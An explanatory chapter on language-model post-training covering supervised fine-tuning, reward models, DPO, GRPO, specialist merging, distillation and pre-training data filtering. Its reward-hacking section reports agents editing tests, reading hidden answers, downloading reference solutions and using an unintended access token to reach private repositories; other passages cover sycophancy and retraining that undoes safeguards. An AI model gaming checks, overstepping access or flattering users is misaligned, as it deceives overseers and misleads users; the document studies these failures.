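A template can also switch a model between behaviours. In Jais 3, the opening tag selects either long reasoning or an immediate answer, and the training examples are split almost evenly between the two. Apertus 1.5 has a similar switch, and Xu and colleagues report that turning reasoning on raised the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points.

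Errors in a template can look like errors by the model. An early version of K2-Horizon's template shortened tool definitions and lost some of their fields. As a result, the model used the wrong field names, such as "date_of_birth" where an airline's booking tool required "dob". According to *K2-Horizon*, fixing this raised accuracy on a test of single tool calls from 74.65% to 76.98%.

### Where the examples come from

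People wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, and human annotators still supply knowledge that models lack. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a 123-billion-parameter model that HTX, a Singaporean government agency, developed with the French company Mistral AI. Automatic captions tend to describe local landmarks generically, for example as a "playground", so Singaporean annotators rewrote them with details such as "Toa Payoh Dragon Playground". Annotators make mistakes and have their own habits, so HTX gave them a common guide and checked whether they agreed with each other.

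Stronger models can write far more examples, but a model trained on them also copies patterns nobody intended. In one snapshot of the K2 Team's synthetic data, 9.2% of examples mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level that no instruction had set. Some teacher models called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. One agent record passed all the early checks even though the agent had sent the same useless command 819 times, with new reasoning each time. The team now runs every example through a program that rejects these patterns and calls to tools that don't exist.

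Wrong answers are harder to catch. The Jais team had a large model audit the answers in a synthetic question set used just before fine-tuning. From this audit, the team estimated that 18.6% were wrong, from about 10% in school-level humanities to about 75% in research-level algebra and physics. After repairs and deletions, it still estimated an error rate of at least 9%. In the team's generated multiple-choice questions, the correct option was the longest 38% to 57% of the time, against about 25% by chance, so a model trained on them could learn to pick the longest option.

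A student model can learn from a teacher's token probabilities as well as its text. Phoenix-VL's loss has a second term that trains the student to match the probabilities that a larger model, Mistral Large 3, assigns to each possible next token. The student therefore also learns which other continuations are likely under the teacher.

The teacher can also have an easier task than the student. For questions about long documents, the K2 Team shows the teacher a few short passages, then replaces them with the full document in the training example. The teacher reads only about 2,000 tokens, but the student has to find the answer in up to 512k.

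For coding tasks, the K2 Team adds an advisor, a second model that can see the reference solution and the hidden tests. When the first model is about to submit flawed work, the advisor inserts a hint into the first model's reasoning without revealing the solution. The first model solved 54.1% of about 169,000 tasks on its own, and rerunning its failures with the advisor raised the total to 73.0%. A second attempt without hints would also have solved some of those tasks, so the hints account for only part of the increase.

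A model can also learn from its own attempts, if a check such as a unit test filters out the failures. The attempts that pass match the model's abilities and style, but they contain little that it could not already do. A check on the final answer also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

For *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft studied fine-tuning on reasoning records from the model's own reinforcement learning. Training on about a million records was enough to match the model that wrote them. Training on many more brought little benefit and risked making the model's output so uniform that later reinforcement learning had little to explore. Records from very early in the run made the model worse. Using only records from the final checkpoint also gave weaker results, possibly because those records were less varied. For the same number of tokens, adding new prompts helped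 more than adding attempts at the same prompts.

Surprisingly, a training set that included records with wrong final answers worked about as well as one with only correct records. Microsoft still used only correct records because it had more than enough of them. The K2 Team trained its flagship model on both correct and incorrect records for 280 billion tokens, then on only correct ones for the last 50 billion, while the learning rate fell.

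### From a thousand examples to 330 billion tokens

A 2023 experiment suggested that fine-tuning might need very little data. Chunting Zhou and colleagues created LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The team argued that a model learns almost everything in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to answer in.

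The K2-Horizon flagship's 330 billion tokens are about 440,000 times as many as LIMA's. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. LIMA's examples were mostly single questions and answers, whereas one long agent record can contain 512k tokens, about 70% of LIMA's dataset. An agent also has to learn things that ordinary web text rarely shows, such as what to do when a command hangs. LIMA's result is still good evidence that a capable base model can quickly learn the manner of an assistant. But LIMA didn't test long jobs with tools, and even in conversation the judges preferred GPT-4's answers to LIMA's more than half the time.

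### Before, after or between rounds of reinforcement learning

| Model | Place of supervised fine-tuning | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | First step of post-training | About 13,000 prompts |
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 (2026) | First step of post-training | About 16B tokens |
| Jais 3 (2026) | After continued pre-training, before reinforcement learning | About 41B tokens |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | After mid-training, with no reinforcement learning | 270B tokens |
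| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | After reinforcement learning and merging | 330B tokens |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | Between rounds of reinforcement learning | About a million records at a time |

Most developers, including Apertus 1.5's, start post-training with supervised fine-tuning because a model learns little from reinforcement learning if it can't yet follow the required format or finish a task. The K2 Team could start its flagship model's post-training with reinforcement learning because the mid-training data already contained agent records in the chat template.

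Microsoft had no such data, so it began reinforcement learning with a mid-trained model that had never seen a reasoning record. A plain-text prompt described a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering, and reinforcement learning gradually improved what the model wrote after it. Microsoft then reformatted records from this training into its chat template and fine-tuned the mid-trained model on them, to carry over the skills already learned by trial and error. It repeated the procedure when a run collapsed or a better base model became available, and later used fine-tuning to combine three specialist models. Fine-tuning on these records also gave Microsoft a chance to remove attempts that had scored highly by cheating.

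Fine-tuning K2-Horizon after reinforcement learning nearly eliminated a problem that reinforcement learning had barely reduced. Commands sometimes hang in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the agent has to decide how to respond. After mid-training, the flagship model sent interrupt or exit commands for at least five turns in a row in 12.9% of trials. This rate was 11.6% after reinforcement learning and below 1% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data probably explains the drop. In its records from the same kind of terminal, the agent simply waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output. In similar records from the last step of mid-training, the agent waited in none of the 446 such turns.

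Fine-tuning also taught the model the response format of this test's harness. The harness rejected 3.26 responses per trial before fine-tuning and 0.11 at release, so some of the rise in the pass rate during fine-tuning reflects familiarity with one harness. Still, the dense 32-billion-parameter model passed 62.6% of trials, against the flagship's 70.2%, without any reinforcement learning of its own. This suggests that imitation can pass on much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because the models it learned from had presumably undergone a lot of it.

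### Passes, replay and long examples

Developers with little data repeated it many times. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT for 16 passes over its demonstrations. The loss on held-out examples started rising after the first pass, but people preferred the answers of models trained for longer. LIMA's developers used 15 passes. The Jais team had 22 million examples and used most of them once, but repeated a few small, valuable sets up to about six times.

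As in mid-training, developers use replay to limit forgetting. HTX and Mistral AI added about 10% pre-training text to Phoenix-VL's fine-tuning data, partly to preserve safe behaviour. The Jais team used 25%, drawn from K2-Horizon's mid-training data. The team had compared shares of 10%, 25% and 50% during continued pre-training and found that 25% best balanced learning Arabic with keeping older skills. That may not be the best share for fine-tuning, which uses very different text.

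Fine-tuning on short examples can again weaken a model's ability to use long documents. Microsoft saw this when it fine-tuned on reasoning traces from earlier runs with lower length limits, and it added mid-training data to prevent the problem. Phoenix-VL's fine-tuning data included long examples, and Apertus 1.5 went through a separate long-context round. Questions about long documents made up 17% of Jais 3's fine-tuning mix. The Jais team packed whole conversations into sequences of 128k tokens and blocked attention between conversations.

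Most Jais 3 models have an advertised context window of 512k, inherited from K2-Horizon, but their continued pre-training used 8k sequences and their fine-tuning stopped at 128k. Users should test them at the full length before relying on it.

### Facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know may teach it to answer confidently even when it doesn't know the answer. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning a Google model on factual questions and varying how many of the answers it already knew. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly. Once it had learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions, including ones it could previously answer. Stopping training early prevented most of these additional mistakes.

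A developer can instead include examples in which the model declines to answer. For each factual question, the K2 Team collects four attempts and keeps those that are either fully correct or admit to not knowing. The attempts need to come from the model being trained, because another model's attempts would reflect the limits of that other model's knowledge.

Most of the flagship's reduction in made-up answers came during SFT, which raised its non-hallucination score from 34.9% to 74.7%. The model became more cautious, but its share of correct answers fell by only 1.5 points.

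### Repetitive loops

Small models in particular can get stuck repeating a passage until they reach the token limit. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, and fine-tuning can make the problem worse. In tests of Jais 3, the share of responses containing a loop rose during supervised fine-tuning in all six models.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | After loop repair | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
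| 0.9B | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 7B | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 375B | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average of all six | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

These rates come from a stress test with little randomness in the choice of tokens, which makes loops more common than in normal use.

The repair is a short extra stage called final token preference optimisation (FTPO). The K2 Team used it on its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models, and *Jais 3* gives the details. The fine-tuned model first generates answers until a program has found thousands of loops. For each one, the program marks the token $r$ at which the first repetition starts, and collects a set $C$ of other tokens that the model considered plausible at that point. Training then raises the score $z_c$ of each alternative above the score $z_r$ of the looping token, by minimising

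$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,2-(z_c - z_r)}\right)$$

The weight $w_c$ shrinks to zero as the alternative's lead approaches 2, so training stops increasing the lead once it is large enough. A second term keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their old values.

*Antislop* (2025) introduced FTPO, a method for suppressing overused phrases, and compared it with the more common direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a 12-billion-parameter model. FTPO could teach the model nearly all the preferences with little damage, whereas DPO did substantial damage once it had taught more than about 40% of them.

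The K2 Team reports that FTPO removed almost all runaway responses and left standard benchmark scores unchanged. Agentic tasks improved the most, since a single endless response can stall a whole job. For Jais 3, the same program found the loops for training and measured the result. It detects exact repeats of up to about 1,000 characters, so it could have missed longer or slightly reworded loops in both steps.

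## Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, but judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning train a model on these judgements, such as which of two answers a person preferred or whether a program passed its tests.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Suppose a visitor asks the assistant on our museum's website why there are two high tides a day, and the model drafts two answers. Raters may disagree about whether an answer deserves six or eight points out of ten, but they can usually say which of the two is better. A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is normally a copy of a language model that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Training minimises the pairwise loss

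$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The value of $\sigma$ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between two answers to the same prompt matters, so scores for different prompts are not directly comparable.

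InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Microsoft's reward model, described in *MAI-Thinking-1*, instead reads several answers together and writes a score from 1 to 5 for each. Scores after the first are noisier, so Microsoft runs the model once per answer, putting a different answer first each time, and uses only that answer's score. The reward is the probability the model assigns to a score of 5.

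### A penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual objective with a reward model is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model shifts towards answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

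The KL penalty is used because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Leo Gao and colleagues showed this problem in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on its choices. When they optimised answers against a small reward model, the scores it gave kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. In their tests, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

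An update also needs a baseline, because the same score can be good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. The baseline is the expected reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the baseline. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses another network to estimate the expected reward at each token and limits how much each update can change the model. PPO therefore needs four networks: the model, its frozen copy, the reward model and the network that estimates the baseline.

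### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

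The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the pairwise loss. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.49 if the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely.

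DPO is simple and stable, but it trains on stored pairs, which become less relevant as the model changes. Developers can keep the pairs more relevant by collecting new answers in rounds. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes six rounds for Llama 3, each using a reward model to select the best of several answers for fine-tuning, followed by DPO. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can make the preferred answer less likely if the rejected one falls further. Olmo 3 used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

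### Comparing attempts within a group

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes PPO's baseline network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score is the baseline. Attempt $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to correct our museum's tide table, and two pass the site's tests. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each failing one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the two passing attempts and lowers it for every token in the other six.

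| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | none |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | none | – |

The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score, so the K2 Team discards such groups. Tasks must therefore be neither too easy nor impossible. For its reasoning specialist, the team had the mid-trained model attempt each candidate task eight times, removed the tasks it solved seven or eight times, and kept 7,500 of the hardest remaining ones.

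All tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so a passing attempt's mistakes are reinforced along with its good steps. This should average out over many attempts, but it makes learning from long jobs slow. *K2-Horizon* describes two other problems with long jobs. If a sandbox crashes, a score of zero would wrongly penalise the model, so the team drops the whole group of attempts. Dropping only the crashed attempt would bias the group's average, because long attempts crash more often. Some attempts also take far longer than others, so the team updates the weights while attempts are still running. It corrects for the difference between old and new weights, and discards attempts containing text generated with weights more than five updates old.

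The K2 Team used no KL penalty. This is easier to justify when the reward is a test result, since a test does not become unreliable just because an answer is unusual. The model can still learn to pass the test without solving the problem.

### Feedback from written principles

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and a developer that revises its standards for good behaviour has to collect new ones. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of this work with AI feedback in a method called Constitutional AI. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers according to short written principles, and supervised fine-tuning trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle drawn from the list. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human ratings of helpfulness, then used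 it to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harmlessness.

Developers now often write a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each task. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that compares its own answers against rubrics and keeps improving as a judge by also learning from tasks with checkable results. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number. Instead, the model itself judges each attempt by reasoning about it with a rubric, and is trained by reinforcement learning to judge well. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. One risk is that a model judging its own answers may miss its own mistakes.

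AI judges also have predictable biases. Microsoft found that rubrics made answers longer and more heavily styled, so it worked out an acceptable range of lengths for each prompt and penalised answers outside it.

### Conduct and checkable ability

Developers use reinforcement learning to shape a model's conduct and to improve its ability. Conduct includes tone, honesty and clarity, which a program usually can't check, so the reward comes from human preferences or AI judges. For mathematics, programming and similar work, automatic checks can supply the reward. Microsoft found these verifiable rewards harder to exploit, and more stable when the model trained repeatedly on the same prompts.

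Some aspects of conduct are checkable too. A program can count the words in an answer that should have fewer than ten. Conversely, the quality of a business report is partly a matter of judgement. The K2-Horizon flagship's five specialists show the range:

| Specialist | Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Solve problems, mainly in mathematics, science and coding | Rules and tests, with an AI judge for some answers |
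| Search | Answer questions that need several searches | AI judge that compares the answer with a known one |
| Tool use | Work with a live database, sometimes for a simulated user | Checks on the final database, plus an AI judge |
| Knowledge work | Produce files in a sandbox | AI judge that inspects the files |
| Instruction following | Obey constraints, recall facts or admit not knowing | Programs for constraints, AI judges for most of the rest |

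The exact scores matter a lot on the factual questions. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission of not knowing 0.25, except on questions the model was supposed to decline, where only declining scored anything. On a question that clearly has an answer, guessing therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. This may be one reason why the specialist's non-hallucination score rose only from 15.1% to 20.8%.

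When several rewards are added together, a high score on a trivial goal can make up for a low score on an important one. Microsoft avoids this for some prompts by counting a less important reward only if all the answers in a group tie on the more important ones. For other prompts, it gives an unsafe answer the lowest reward, however well written the answer is.

### New ability or greater reliability

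A higher average score can mean that a model solves new tasks or that it succeeds more consistently on tasks it could already solve. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on mathematics and code, but the base models did better when both they and the trained models were allowed enough attempts, often hundreds. Training had made solutions the base models could already produce more likely, without adding new ones.

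The K2 Team's result for knowledge work is more encouraging. During training, pass@1 rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and pass@32, the share of tasks solved in at least one of 32 attempts, rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was in reliability, but fewer tasks also went unsolved in all 32 attempts. These were training tasks graded by an AI judge, and 32 attempts may be too few to reveal everything the starting model could do.

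Reward curves can also exaggerate progress. The team subtracted points for malformed or repeated tool calls. With these penalties included, the knowledge-work specialist's reward rose by 21 points, but its task score rose by only 11. The share of attempts with an invalid tool call fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, mostly within the first 30 steps. The search specialist's average rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but this average excludes attempts that ran out of context, which became more common. If those attempts count as failures, the average rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%.

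### Specialists

A single reinforcement learning run can cover every kind of task. Skills learned in one domain then immediately help in others, but a domain with strong signals can improve while the others get worse, and a failure in one domain can spread to others. The K2 Team chose separate specialists partly to avoid these problems and partly because different teams could work on different clusters with their own settings. Lambert and Timbers give similar reasons for the wider popularity of specialists in 2026.

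The developer must then combine the specialists, which the K2 Team did by merging their weights. Averaging the weights of five specialists would dilute their skills. If only one of them changed a weight by 0.01, the average would change by 0.002. The team therefore averaged each weight's change over only the specialists that had changed it, so it kept a change made by a single specialist in full. All the specialists had changed the weights for attention and for the experts that process every token, and the team merged these differently. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of directions and a strength for each, and the team combined the specialists' changes in direction while keeping the original strengths. In a check, ignoring the changes in strength lost a median of only 1.4% of each update.

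| Test | Before RL | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (knowledge work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 |

The merged model lost about a third of the gain on τ³-Banking but beat the specialists on four of these six tests. The K2 Team attributes the better results to skills transferring between domains. The rise on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which no specialist had trained for, supports that explanation.

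### Distilling several teachers

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI used on-policy distillation instead. The student writes an attempt, and the specialist for that kind of task acts as its teacher, giving a probability for each token. Training on its own attempts lets the student practise recovering from its mistakes, which it can't do in ordinary distillation, where it trains on the teacher's text. It also gets a signal at every token instead of one score at the end.

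The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an early version with several teachers. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the first term is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. The second term adds an ordinary reward for the result, so the student can surpass its teachers. Xiaomi's student matched or beat the best teacher in most domains. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combined twelve specialists without the second term. Its developers left that term out because they only wanted to match the teachers.

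DeepSeek distilled more than ten teachers into V4 and compared the full probability distributions, minimising

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a teacher and $w_i$ its weight. Using only the token the student happened to choose takes less computing but gives noisy updates, and DeepSeek says it often makes training unstable. The full comparison covers more than 100,000 vocabulary entries per token. To save memory, DeepSeek stores each teacher's final vector and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

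Kimi K3 had nine teachers, according to Neurohive, one for each combination of three domains (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) and three levels of reasoning effort. Each task had a token budget, and an attempt that exceeded it received a reward of −1. Moonshot AI started with large budgets and reduced them to produce teachers that used fewer tokens. A distilled student can learn to imitate a different teacher for each setting, while merging two full-strength models would not easily preserve these differences in effort.

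DeepSeek argues that distillation avoids the losses common with merging and with mixed reinforcement learning. Other evidence is divided. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites one study of text specialists in which merging recovered most of the gains, and another in which a uniform average closed less than half the gap between the base model and the teachers. Its own merge, of specialists that handle images as well as text, closed 67% of the gap. The K2 Team's better results are probably due partly to its more careful merging. However, it did not distil the same five specialists to compare distillation with merging. Merging takes only minutes, so a developer can try it first and then distil the merged model, as the K2 Team did with its 0.9-billion-parameter model.

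Microsoft, which combined its specialists by supervised fine-tuning, finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

### More post-training for Kimi K3

In October 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company describes on its Kimi blog as K3 with substantially more post-training compute. K3's reinforcement learning had covered three broad domains, while K3.1 Pro was trained jointly across hundreds of narrower ones. To make this possible, the company reworked its training software, sandboxes and checks on task quality.

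Moonshot AI reports gains in every domain. On its own test of long coding jobs, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. These results are good evidence that joint training can work at a large scale without reducing performance in some domains. They do not show how much of the gain came from compute alone, because K3.1 Pro also has sparser attention and Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from its training data.

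### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. An agent repairing our tide table could edit the tests, or hard-code the times they check for and leave the calculation broken. Either hack would earn the same reward as a real repair.

Microsoft used a language model to review attempts at software tasks, and people checked the ones it flagged. Some agents looked for the original fix on the internet or in the project's saved history, and some tampered with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history, kept some tests hidden and restored altered test files before grading. Agents could still interfere with the testing software, for example by redefining what counts as equal, so Microsoft continued monitoring them. Moonshot AI gave K3 feedback from one verifier during a task and scored the result with a hidden verifier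 that used different scenarios.

The K2 Team put a GitHub access token in its sandboxes so that agents could make more requests, but at first the token also gave them unintended access to the team's private repositories, which contained solutions to the tasks.

The team later audited the finished flagship on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model had passed 500 of 712 trials, and an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the full record of each pass. It flagged 24 of them, or 4.8%, on 10 of the 89 tasks:

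- In eight, the agent read the expected answer in the task's own scripts.
- In five, it copied the fix from the public repository of the project concerned.
- In five, it used correct results visible in the supplied files.
- In four, it downloaded the benchmark's reference solution.
- In two, it made the tests pass without solving the task.

Counting these as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one case, the agent had accidentally caused the deletion of the data it was meant to recover. It found an access token, located the task on GitHub and wrote "Jackpot!" in its reasoning. The word appeared in four of the 500 passes, and the judge flagged all four.

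The audit shows why a pass rate alone is weak evidence of ability, and why developers need to check what their agents did. It does not establish that reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat, because the K2 Team did not use this benchmark for reinforcement learning, and the audit covered only the final model, whose supervised fine-tuning data included incorrect records. The audit may also have missed some cases, since it relied on a single AI judge.

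### Sycophancy

Training on human ratings can teach a model to please users instead of informing them. If a user writes "There's only one high tide a day, right?", an answer that agrees may be rated higher than one that corrects the mistake. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied this tendency, called sycophancy, in 2023. In a set of human comparisons, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

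The same failure appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the effect of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

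A direct test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same factual question several times, changing only the opinion the user expresses. An honest model's answer should stay the same. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix sycophancy, because the raters' own preferences cause it.

### Loss of variety

Training that keeps rewarding the same successful answers can leave a model writing nearly the same thing every time. Developers track this with entropy, which for one token is

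$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

summed over the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% and a 1% chance give 0.06. When entropy falls close to zero, GRPO stops working. With a 25% chance of success and independent attempts, only about 10% of groups of eight contain no success. If all eight attempts are the same, every group is a complete success or a complete failure, and there is nothing to compare.

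When the K2 Team applied its mathematics training to a later mid-training checkpoint of its smallest model, the model collapsed in this way and its scores fell. Alternating between mathematics and coding fixed the problem, and mathematics scores began to rise again after the coding stage. For two of the flagship's specialists, the team added a small reward for entropy.

Average scores can hide a milder loss of variety, because pass@1 may keep rising while pass@k stalls or falls. In conversation, a model that has lost variety answers different requests with the same structure and phrases. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made answers much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, although the model also performed better on unfamiliar prompts.

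## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Post-training can teach a model to refuse a dangerous request, but the knowledge stays in its weights, and a user may find a prompt that gets around the refusal. A model cannot reveal how to make a virus spread more easily if it never learned how. Some developers therefore remove hazardous text before training, along with low-quality text and personal data.

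The argument for keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is strongest when the weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, and can repair a safeguard that fails. But nobody can take back weights that people have downloaded, and anyone with a copy can retrain it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, could consistently undo earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning seems to suppress abilities without removing them, and more fine-tuning can bring them back.

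### A two-step filter

*Deep Ignorance* describes one such filter in full. The researchers, mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, targeted biology that overlaps with weapons research but is fairly harmless in itself. The public benchmark WMDP-Bio tests this knowledge and comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects.

First, a language model drew up a list of keywords from those documents. A program searches every training document for them. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two keywords and stay in the corpus without further checks. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which estimates whether the text is about the unwanted subject. If our museum's website had a page on a cholera outbreak among sailors, words like "pathogen" might flag it, but the classifier should let it through. Because the classifier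 checks so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The first model was trained on all of this data. For the second, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in mid-training. The third used the same filtered pre-training data as the second, but the classifier made the final decision in mid-training and removed 4.96% of the documents. Because the classifier never decided what to remove from the pre-training data, the results provide little evidence of how well the full two-step filter would work there.

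### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio's questions have four options, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a harder version in which the model didn't see the options, and the team compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal vectors when it processes harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

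The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the WMDP documents for two passes. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. They also still lacked the knowledge after retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text, while the same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking. The Wikipedia result matters for ordinary users, who might otherwise remove a safeguard by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

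The keyword list came from the same collection as the benchmark, so the filter probably fits this test better than it would fit a real hazard, for which nobody has a matching set of documents. The models were also small and briefly trained by current standards, and the questions tested facts rather than the ability to carry out a plan.

The clearest weakness of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject. Combining filtering with circuit breaking also gave better protection against prompts containing worked examples and against direct manipulation of the model's internal vectors. But no combination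 worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP documents with errors and mixing the altered versions into the mid-training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the test. The team suspects that even wrong biology text made the models better at guessing the answers.

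### The cost of putting it back

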